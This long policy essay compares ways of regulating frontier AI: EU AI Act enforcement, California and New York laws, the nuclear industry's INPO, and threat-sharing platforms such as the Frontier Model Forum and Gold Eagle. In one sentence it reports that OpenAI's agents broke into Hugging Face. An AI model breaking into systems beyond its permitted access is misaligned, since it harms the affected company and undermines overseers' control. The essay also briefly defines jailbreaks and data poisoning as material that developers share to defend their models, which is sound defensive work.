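The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had said they would. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market, and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company first.

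The Commission sent its first binding requests in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said they had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. The Commission asked how these companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

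In the enforcement pyramid, companies that talk to the regulator are meant to stay at the bottom, while others receive a formal letter. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a fine may follow. Fines for breaking the Act itself can reach 3 percent of annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The August letters were the Commission's first use of these powers, so they show only that it will take the first step. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would want to know whether the Commission would ever order a popular model off the market.

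### State laws in the United States

California and New York have enacted their own versions. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a different approach in which private bodies would certify models.

| Measure | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who punishes |
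|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent experts write the Code, and each developer writes its own framework | The AI Office, with help from outside evaluators | The Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Each large developer writes and publishes a framework | The state emergency services office receives incident reports, but no outside audit is compulsory | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
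| New York RAISE Act | Each large developer writes and publishes a framework | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | The same private bodies | Courts, where certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits |

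SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own published framework, but no agency has to approve the framework first. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar arrangement. US companies that handled oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and faced penalties of up to $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only after a spill. The weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare developers' promises.

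The states also differ from the EU in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. A developer whose incident must be reported under all three laws would have to meet the shortest deadline. The fines differ far more than the deadlines. A penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the state laws rely mostly on bad publicity and the fear of stricter laws.

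Of the proposals, SB 813 best fits the comparison with credit rating firms, because developers would go to a private body for a certificate with legal value. If several such bodies competed for customers, the most lenient might do well. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have AI auditors register with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. Registration would make it easier to identify a bad auditor, but it would not change who pays for the audit.

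### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear power is the standard example of an industry that polices itself well with a regulator behind it. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade each plant. The public does not see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, makes the binding rules, and can fine a company or shut its reactor down. The two bodies work closely, and together they prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the latest US report under that international convention.

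The main study of INPO, political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, concludes that self-regulation was surprisingly successful. The title refers to the first reason, which is that after Three Mile Island every company understood that one more accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The second is peer pressure, since a chief executive whose plant did badly had to face the other chief executives. Rees also stresses that the industry developed a shared idea of what a responsible operator does, and he calls the result "communitarian regulation". Finally, INPO could turn to the NRC if a company ignored it.

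INPO may also have had financial leverage. A commenter on nuclear engineer Jack Devanney's blog claims that early INPO leaders got a couple of chief executives fired and could threaten a company's insurance, because the companies partly owned the insurer. This recollection is unverified, but it would help explain why executives took a private body's grades so seriously.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and the companies gained experience. The watchdog group POGO doubts that the NRC was an effective backstop. It quotes a commissioner who complained in 1985 that the agency was eager to stymie its own ability to regulate, and who cited an official estimate of about even odds of another severe accident within twenty years. No such accident happened, either because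 INPO compensated for a weak regulator, because the regulator was better than its critics thought, or because the estimate was too high.

Rees's conditions hold only partly for AI developers, whose fates are linked more loosely than those of nuclear companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers also faced harder questions about their tests. But a developer can profit from a rival's trouble, which a nuclear company could not. In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own region, so they could send engineers to help another company's plant without losing customers. When Anthropic had to switch off two models in June, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google.

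Frontier AI has no peer inspection. The EU's Code asks for independent evaluators, but each developer chooses its own, and nobody gathers the chief executives to compare results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, publicly grades developers on matters such as incident reporting, but as an outsider it cannot inspect their data centers. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed could come closer to INPO if it inspected companies as well as models, and if a bad grade had consequences.

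AI developers have only partly established shared professional standards. They share ordinary security practices, such as limiting access to model weights, but they have had little time to learn how to test autonomous agents well, and the models change within months. Nuclear operators, by contrast, ran broadly similar reactors for decades and knew a good deal about how those reactors failed.

The EU now has a background regulator with serious powers. In the US, the federal government tests models under voluntary agreements, and the state laws carry small fines. Even a strong regulator can change with the political climate. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) notes that the second Trump administration has given very high priority to approving reactors quickly. The group recommends abolishing mandatory hearings, but also giving the NRC enough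 staff in key offices. Faster approval need not weaken regulation, but companies will cooperate less if they come to believe the government wants only speed.

On balance, AI developers meet Rees's conditions less well than nuclear companies did. Since they have weaker reasons to discipline each other, an AI version of INPO would need more legal pressure than the original did.

### Objections and replies

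The most common objection to co-regulation is that the regulator will come to serve the companies it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the closeness that allows cooperation also makes capture and corruption more likely. They propose giving a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, access to the same information as the regulator and the chance to object. This sometimes worked in mining. For example, protests by local miners made the US mine safety agency withdraw its approval of plans to support mine roofs. The EU has adopted only part of this remedy. Outsiders took part in drafting the Code, but the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries. Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as exactly how a developer guards its weights, but a poor reason to hide whether the developer kept its own deadlines.

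Another objection is that written rules cannot keep up with AI development. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in this field. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that rules for one company can change faster than rules for an industry, because they set no precedent for other companies. The Code applies this logic to developers' frameworks, which developers are expected to keep at the state of the art.

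However, a phrase like "state of the art" is hard to enforce. Many countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, and defendants easily found an eminent accountant to say that theirs were. Ayres and Braithwaite would have each company state precisely what it will do, so that a court can tell whether it did. For an AI developer, a promise to "monitor agents appropriately" would be almost useless. A court could enforce a promise that a person will review every outside network connection within an hour, but such a specific promise would soon be out of date, so the company would have to keep rewriting it.

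Critics also fear that companies will learn to fill in forms instead of improving security. US coal companies did this when they had to write plans for controlling dust. Officials told Braithwaite that about 90 percent of the submissions were questionnaires the agency had supplied. But the plans for mine roofs could be enforced. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for not following the company's own approved plan. Paperwork is useful if someone later checks it against what happened. The Code makes some checking possible by requiring developers to submit at least five random samples from each relevant model test, so the AI Office does not have to rely on the developer's summary. This helps more with testing than with security, where the AI Office would have to inspect the defenses themselves.

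The hardest objection to answer is that governments know too little about frontier models to supervise anyone. In May 2026 the European Commission still had no access to Mythos Preview, although the British AI Security Institute had tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The co-regulatory reply is that the state does not have to match the companies' expertise, because it supervises the inspectors. Even in nuclear power, Ayres and Braithwaite report, the US government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities a year. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had engineers who could recognize a bad inspection, and a regulator without that ability will approve whatever it receives. The European Commission can now appoint independent experts, which should help if they do not depend on the developers for future contracts.

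Ayres and Braithwaite add that government inspectors have one advantage over company staff, which is that they move from firm to firm and can pass one company's solution on to another that still has the problem. In AI, a sharing forum could do some of this without inspectors, but a developer that is behind on security may not volunteer to learn, whereas an inspector can visit it anyway.

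## What the AI platforms have delivered so far

### The Frontier Model Forum

A developer in the Frontier Model Forum can learn how a competitor that is also a member closed a security hole, without waiting for an inspector. The members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the main public account of how the agreement has worked.

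The Forum gives examples of what members may send each other under the agreement's three categories (flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities). They can share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and cases of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change how it behaves. They can also describe a likely attacker or the technical signs of an attack. Under the last category, they can report on models' ability to help build biological or nuclear weapons, break into computers or act without supervision.

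The Forum describes its handling rules only in general terms. Exchanges are confidential, members keep their intellectual property, and lawyers have designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, a concern because the members compete for the same customers. Outsiders cannot tell from this how quickly a warning reaches other members, or whether a recipient may pass it to a government agency.

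The Forum says that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. A developer could run a competitor's collection against its own model, see which prompts succeed, and strengthen its safeguards before customers try them. That would pass the test for operational output. But the Forum names no member that did this and gives no number of warnings, fixes or blocked accounts, so nobody outside the Forum can check the claim. I find it plausible, since a jailbreak is easy to share and often works on more than one company's model.

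The Forum describes its preparation for rules more specifically than its other results. It has used the shared information to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, along with datasets for evaluating models. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from a researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads. The same information may well have served as both a warning and preparation, since a prompt that a member sends as a warning can become a test case in a guide. The Forum can discuss the guide publicly but not the warning, so outsiders may overestimate how much of its work is preparation.

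The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing information with governments and others as well as among companies. In February, though, it still listed further channels to governments as something it might build if needed, and it planned to start with a pilot with non-member frontier developers. Until such channels exist, a warning meant for banks has to reach them another way.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle opened on 14 July 2026, six weeks after President Trump ordered a clearinghouse. Accounts differ on who runs it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury would manage it, with contributions from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. A day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration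 had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. By September, the law firm Wiley described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

The Treasury's leading role makes practical sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August disliked it. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, said that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with the coordinators at Carnegie Mellon University and had working relationships with CISA. She said the Treasury had neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate flaw reports.

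Most of the outside participants are anonymous. The White House (2026) mentioned open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies without naming any. SecurityWeek noted that the White House had not said which AI models were being used or how flaws were ranked. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and a White House official told reporters that models such as Mythos would help look for flaws.

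#### From report to patch

If a power company uses a frontier model to find a flaw in the software that controls its turbines, it can send a report to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a system for handling flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which works with the makers of flawed software, can take up the case. Gold Eagle is then meant to get validated information and patches to software vendors, federal agencies and the operators of critical systems.

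Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. Wiley's lawyers noted that it also does not take reports of attacks in progress, which companies must send through existing incident channels. Researchers reporting ordinary flaws should keep using VINCE directly.

Officials have described Gold Eagle less ambitiously over time. On launch day a senior White House official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws, according to The Record. A month later CISA described Gold Eagle as software for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates, though it may have been describing only its own part of the work. Fixing flaws takes many more engineers than sorting reports, and the government has not said how many engineers the project has.

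#### Results up to December

The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize reports of flaws and to coordinate checks on them, but it gave no numbers. The senior official said the same day that administrators were still creating a system to distribute the reports without leaking them.

In the latest official description, Jay Gazlay, acting head of vulnerability management at CISA, told a conference on 28 October that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them on arrival, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. It was still preparing after three and a half months, so it was probably not yet working at full scale. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many flaws had been fixed as a result, or how many operators it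 had warned.

Even a published count of fixes would need careful reading. Gazlay said that most flaws can safely go unpatched, because attackers cannot reach the affected system or cannot do much with the flaw. If he is right, Gold Eagle could be succeeding with very few fixes, as long as it picked the dangerous flaws. Picking them is hard, because a flaw that is reported as minor can turn out to be serious. Gazlay said his team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, one that let an attacker disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

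Patches can also do damage. In November the Wall Street Journal attributed outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had identified. The report, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, does not connect the patches with Gold Eagle. A useful set of results would therefore include failures caused by patches as well as the flaws fixed.

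#### What experts hoped for and doubted

Gold Eagle's supporters are right that duplicate reports are a problem. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said that the private mailing list for security flaws in the Linux core had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that their security inbox was receiving about 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Moussouris thought that a clearinghouse could be valuable to maintainers if it checked reports before they arrived, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected.

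She was less hopeful that the order would stop several teams from scanning the same software, because only participants will coordinate their scanning and researchers elsewhere in the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought Gold Eagle could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard doubted the need for validation, since organizations with Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. He expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to use Gold Eagle for those that need national coordination.

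More basically, sorting may not address the shortage at all. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*) that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs than it could finish before AI added to them. His best evidence is CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which has over 1,600 entries with deadlines that bind federal agencies. He said the agencies were missing those deadlines. The government has already validated and ranked these flaws, and it can order the agencies to fix them. If that is not enough to get the flaws patched on time, better ranking alone is unlikely to do much for a hospital that is free to ignore it.

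Krell's argument applies less to small operators than to large ones. A large bank knows which flaws it has and lacks time to fix them, while a small town's water department may not know that a flaw exists. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that sharing could be particularly valuable for local governments and other small operators, which may lack the resources to find or assess such flaws themselves. A clear warning with instructions would give them new information, but there is no public example of Gold Eagle sending one.

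#### Changes of leadership

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, lost his job in November. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. Officials said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post, and Davies has led security at large companies. CISA had only an acting director in August, and in November senators questioned the president's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff.

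Neither Matishak nor the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissal to Gold Eagle's performance. But Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it relies on companies knowing and trusting the officials they deal with, and it has lost its most prominent advocate. The Treasury also suffered a breach in November that forced some of its financial crime systems offline. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* mentions no connection with Gold Eagle, but companies deciding whether to send the Treasury their unpatched flaws will have noticed the breach.

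### CAISI's tests and the planned AI-ISAC

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its testing agreements by May 2026, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. The published count does not show whether any developer changed a model because of an evaluation.

In at least one case, a developer did make a change. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This meets the test for operational output better than almost anything else publicly known about these platforms, because it involves specific flaws, a named recipient and a prompt repair. However, the account comes from OpenAI, and a developer is more likely to publicize a flaw it fixed in a day than one it chose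 not to fix.

The agreements have two limits as a way of sharing information. Each involves only one developer, so a competitor with the same flaw learns about it only if CAISI or the developer discloses it. CAISI is also small. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests, though she thought the new partnerships could bring in more resources. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said that CAISI in turn contributes national security expertise to the company's own tests.

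The US government had also planned a body to spread such information more widely. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a center led by the Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI's help, through which critical infrastructure sectors would share information on AI security threats. It is unclear what became of this plan. In September 2026, Wiley's lawyers listed ways for companies to share AI-discovered software flaws, including Gold Eagle, industry alliances and a new California program, but did not mention an AI-ISAC. The omission suggests that no such center was busy yet, but the evidence is weak because an AI-ISAC would deal with more than software flaws.

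### Japan's working group

Japan's working group first met on 14 May 2026 and has 36 members, including internet banks, the largest commercial banks and AI developers. Its chair is Osamu Terai, chief information security officer of Mizuho, one of the largest banks.

According to CNA, the Financial Services Agency set a three-item agenda: what to do when somebody finds a flaw, how to defend against attacks, and how to plan for threats that nobody can fully contain. The short-term measures that the group published eight days later cover much of this. For example, the advice to set criteria for suspending a service is contingency planning for an attack that succeeds. The group therefore delivered quickly on its own agenda, though its work consisted of preparing rules.

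It is harder to say what the members changed, because the meetings are confidential and a bank that found a security flaw in its network would have good reason not to announce it. For some Japanese institutions, the most tangible change was access to Mythos Preview. Two days before the first meeting, the agency would not say whether any bank had formally asked for access. The US Treasury secretary met the Japanese finance minister in Tokyo that same day. The access seems to have come from the understanding between the two governments rather than from the working group.

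The agency was also considering whether to share information with US and other foreign authorities. This would let a bank in New York learn of a flaw found by a bank in Tokyo. Neither the May measures nor the group's membership makes that possible.

### The European Union's plan and its wait for access

The EU also started with a document, the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of 7 July 2026. The plan promises two things that resemble a security cooperation platform. One is a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI systems for cyber defense, which the Commission will develop with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The other is a secure platform where organizations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration can test AI tools before relying on them.

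Both were plans in July. The Commission's page, last updated on 24 November, still describes them in the future tense, though that wording may be out of date. The action plan also promises a competition for AI security tools and better implementation of existing EU laws. It contained nothing a hospital could use on the day it came out, and hospitals had to wait for the test platform.

The EU's long wait for Anthropic's models shows the need for a blueprint. In May the Commission still had no access to Mythos Preview. Euronews reported on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5, a later model, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By comparison, some Japanese banks had Mythos Preview within about two months of its announcement.

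During those three months, companies in the partner group could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in their own systems, but ENISA could not use the model to advise anyone else. An agreed procedure could shorten the next wait if developers accept it. But the EU cannot control the whole process, because the US government showed in June that it can restrict foreigners' use of these models.

Access to the model is an input, and it will produce an operational result if ENISA uses the model to find a flaw and somebody fixes it.

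### Akrites, Lightwell and Athena

While governments were setting up these bodies, companies and foundations announced at least five projects to deal with AI-discovered flaws in open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The three best known differ mainly in who gets the fix. Suppose that a bank uses a frontier model and finds a flaw in an old version of a software library:

- IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, announced in May, repairs the exact version that the bank runs. The bank sends in its report, Red Hat's engineers write a patch and agree it with the library's maintainers, and the bank receives a signed, ready-built package. This service was open only to founding partners at first. A second one gives a wider group of users a stream of checked packages.
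- With Chainguard's Athena, announced in mid-June, the bank pools its finding with those of other members. Chainguard privately builds a repaired version for members to use before anyone discloses the flaw. Members that run networks or security products block attacks on it in the meantime, which helps when there is no clean patch yet.
- The Linux Foundation's Akrites, announced at the end of June, sends the fix to the library's own maintainers so that everyone who uses the library can have it. A shared response team checks the report, removes duplicates and submits a patch for the maintainers to review. Akrites requires anyone who wants its help with a flaw to supply a patch too.

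All three platforms have attracted major companies. Lightwell has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers, and its early adopters include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa. Athena's partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and Corridor. Corridor employs Alex Stamos, so he has a stake in the private coordination he praises. Akrites's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, so members contribute labor as well as information.

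Published results are limited and come from the organizers. Lorenc said in early July, within weeks of Athena's launch, that it had processed over 40,000 flaws, 42 percent of them (about 17,000) critical or serious. He didn't say how many had been repaired, and "processed" could mean anything from logging a report to shipping a repair. Christopher Robinson, the technical head of Akrites, said about two months after its launch that he had received thousands of reports, and estimated that 30 percent were duplicates. Akrites expected to start taking automated reports in September and aimed to produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. Infosecurity Magazine's account of Lightwell includes the size of the investment but not the number of fixes.

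If Robinson's estimate of 30 percent duplicates applied to OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages, removing them would leave about 49, still more than five times as many as the project used to get. His insistence on a patch with every report probably matters more, since maintainers can usually review a good patch faster than they can write one.

The clearest private result comes from a smaller project, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), in which banks such as Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley share the cost of repairs. In a pilot, OSERA added security fixes to old versions of four important Java frameworks, which are toolkits for building applications. Several large banks had been running this software, and each would otherwise have paid to repair it separately. Three member banks then tested the process, from fix to delivery, through their existing systems. The results are reported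 by the organizers themselves, and Infosecurity Magazine does not name the three banks, but it describes finished repairs that reached particular users.

The fifth project, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, has the most members and the vaguest purpose. Its first product, a proposed set of guidelines for sharing lessons from AI agent incidents with other companies, is rule preparation. Robinson said he was still waiting for Nvidia and his own boss to work out what the alliance was for.

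Private projects also raise a question of fairness. Athena's members get repaired software before the public knows about the flaw, while everyone else stays exposed until disclosure. Chainguard can reply that announcing the flaw earlier would expose more people, and that members pay for the work. Akrites comes closest to solving this problem because its repairs go to the whole ecosystem, but it depends on volunteers having time to accept them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had joined none of these projects, said it is much easier to start and promote a community project than to handle disclosure on a large scale. He wants to see public evidence of disclosures before judging the projects.

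Adding up the projects' figures could count the same flaw more than once. JPMorganChase takes part in the three best-known projects, and Akrites is meant to receive reports of flaws from both Lightwell and Athena.

### Verified outputs

Some results are missing from the record because they are secret, and others because the work had not been done. In the table below, "none published" means the public accounts contain no such result, although the platform may have produced one. "None produced" means the organizers described the product as unfinished or planned on the date given. The table includes Project Glasswing for comparison.

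| Platform | Output on the public record | Is it operational? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | A statement that members shared jailbreaks and other threat information, and guidance on dual-use prompts | The sharing may be, but outsiders cannot check it. The guidance is rule preparation. | Number of warnings and examples of fixes: none published |
| Gold Eagle | A statement that it has been receiving and ranking reports since July 2026 | Not shown | Fixes and warnings: none published. Secure distribution system: none produced as of 14 July |
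| CAISI agreements | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and two flaws that OpenAI fixed | Yes, in OpenAI's case | Changes resulting from the 40 evaluations as a whole: none published |
| AI-ISAC | A proposal in the July 2025 action plan | No | Unclear whether the center exists |
| Japan's working group | Short-term measures for financial firms, May 2026 | No, rule preparation | Changes at individual banks: none published |
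| EU action plan | The plan itself, and separately ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | No | Access blueprint and test platform: none produced as of 7 July |
| Akrites | Thousands of reports received, about 30 percent of them duplicates | Not shown | Patches that maintainers accepted: none published. Automated intake: none produced about two months after launch |
| Lightwell | Checked software packages for customers | Probably, if customers install them | Number of flaws fixed: none published |
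| Athena | Over 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July 2026 | Unclear | Number of flaws fixed: none published |
| OSERA | Fixes for four Java frameworks, which three banks used to test the process | Yes, by the organizers' account | Results outside the pilot: none published |
| Project Glasswing | Patches for specific products, including OpenBSD and Firefox | Yes | Results from many partners: none published |

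## Whether the forums' work turns into rules

Many of the platforms' published results are documents, and people who see the forums as preparation for regulation expect some of these to end up in law. One can check by searching later bills for terms, thresholds or templates from the voluntary documents. Shared wording and lawmakers' accounts of where an idea came from are both evidence of influence. The fact that a forum paper came before a bill proves little by itself, because both may be reactions to the same break-in.

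### From voluntary commitments to a duty to publish

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release with help from outsiders, to protect model weights, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Within a week, four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum.

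Some of these promises became legal duties about three months later, in October 2023, when the White House issued an executive order calling for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government their safety test results and how they protected the weights. The commitments fairly clearly influenced the order, since the Biden administration had negotiated them first and the subjects match closely. But an executive order is easy to undo, and President Trump rescinded this one soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

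One detail of the order survived in state law. The order's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number to define a frontier model. The companies' commitments had contained no such number, so this threshold came from officials.

The duty to publish a safety framework has a different history. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would set out which risks the companies considered intolerable and how they would stay below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, but the agreement probably spread the practice, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the month of the deadline.

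SB 53 then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in California. In the law's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some disclosed too little. This is very direct evidence of influence, since lawmakers named the voluntary practice as their starting point.

Even so, lawmakers did not get the idea of a legal duty from voluntary practice. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed compulsory safety protocols in an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Seoul. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, which went much further in other ways, and signed SB 53 a year later. By then most of the big developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, which must have made the new duty harder to oppose.

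SB 53 also left out the most demanding Seoul commitment. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The law does not require developers to stop at any particular level of risk, so a company with a weak framework could comply with it and still break its Seoul promise.

### The Forum's brief and the incident reporting bills

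On 12 May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Two days later it presented the same definitions at a workshop held by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Besides separating the three activities, the Forum made recommendations that a legislator could put straight into a bill:

- A reportable incident should have a narrow definition, tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm.
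- Near misses and minor events should go through voluntary channels.
- The companies that will have to report should help write the definitions.
- Deadlines should leave time to work out what happened.
- Taking part in a sharing forum should not itself trigger a duty to report.

The Forum supports narrow definitions, arguing that an authority flooded with trivial reports will miss the serious ones. This is a fair point, though narrow definitions would also mean less work and less exposure for the Forum's members.

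NIST does not appear to have published guidance based on the workshop, and the bills since May have tended to go the other way. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) introduces six principles for AI legislation that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released on 7 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), she wants developers to report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities, among other things. A model can have a dangerous capability even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The Forum's members already tell each other about such capabilities voluntarily, and Cantwell's plan would require them to tell the government.

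One House bill fits the Forum's advice better. It would support voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems, separately from any mandatory incident reports. But security specialists kept flaw reports separate from breach notices long before the Forum existed, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the bill.

The clearest borrowing in this area is from a state law, California's SB 53, into a bill drafted by Anthropic, a Forum member. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. As Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes it, developers would report "critical safety incidents", which is California's term, to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it threatened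 to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or severely injure more than 50 people, the same figures as in SB 53.

Some matches are much weaker evidence of borrowing. Anthropic's draft would give an outside evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. But a 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure sets the same deadline for cyber incidents, as do European privacy rules for data breaches, so anyone drafting a reporting duty might choose 72 hours without having read the RAISE Act.

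### From voluntary tests to compulsory ones

CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Several lawmakers want to make outside testing compulsory, but they disagree about who should do it.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page AI discussion draft on 4 June. They introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Private organizations licensed by the government would compete to do the reviews.

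This would make testing compulsory without building on CAISI's tests. The license model has another likely source, the non-profit Fathom. On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom (2026) said that it had developed and championed independent verification, and thanked the sponsors for including improvements from across the field. The claim is believable because the idea was already in California's SB 813 a year earlier and the bill closely matches what Fathom advocates, though an advocacy group has reason to claim credit. If the claim is right, the bill's most distinctive feature came from ordinary lobbying and owes little to any forum.

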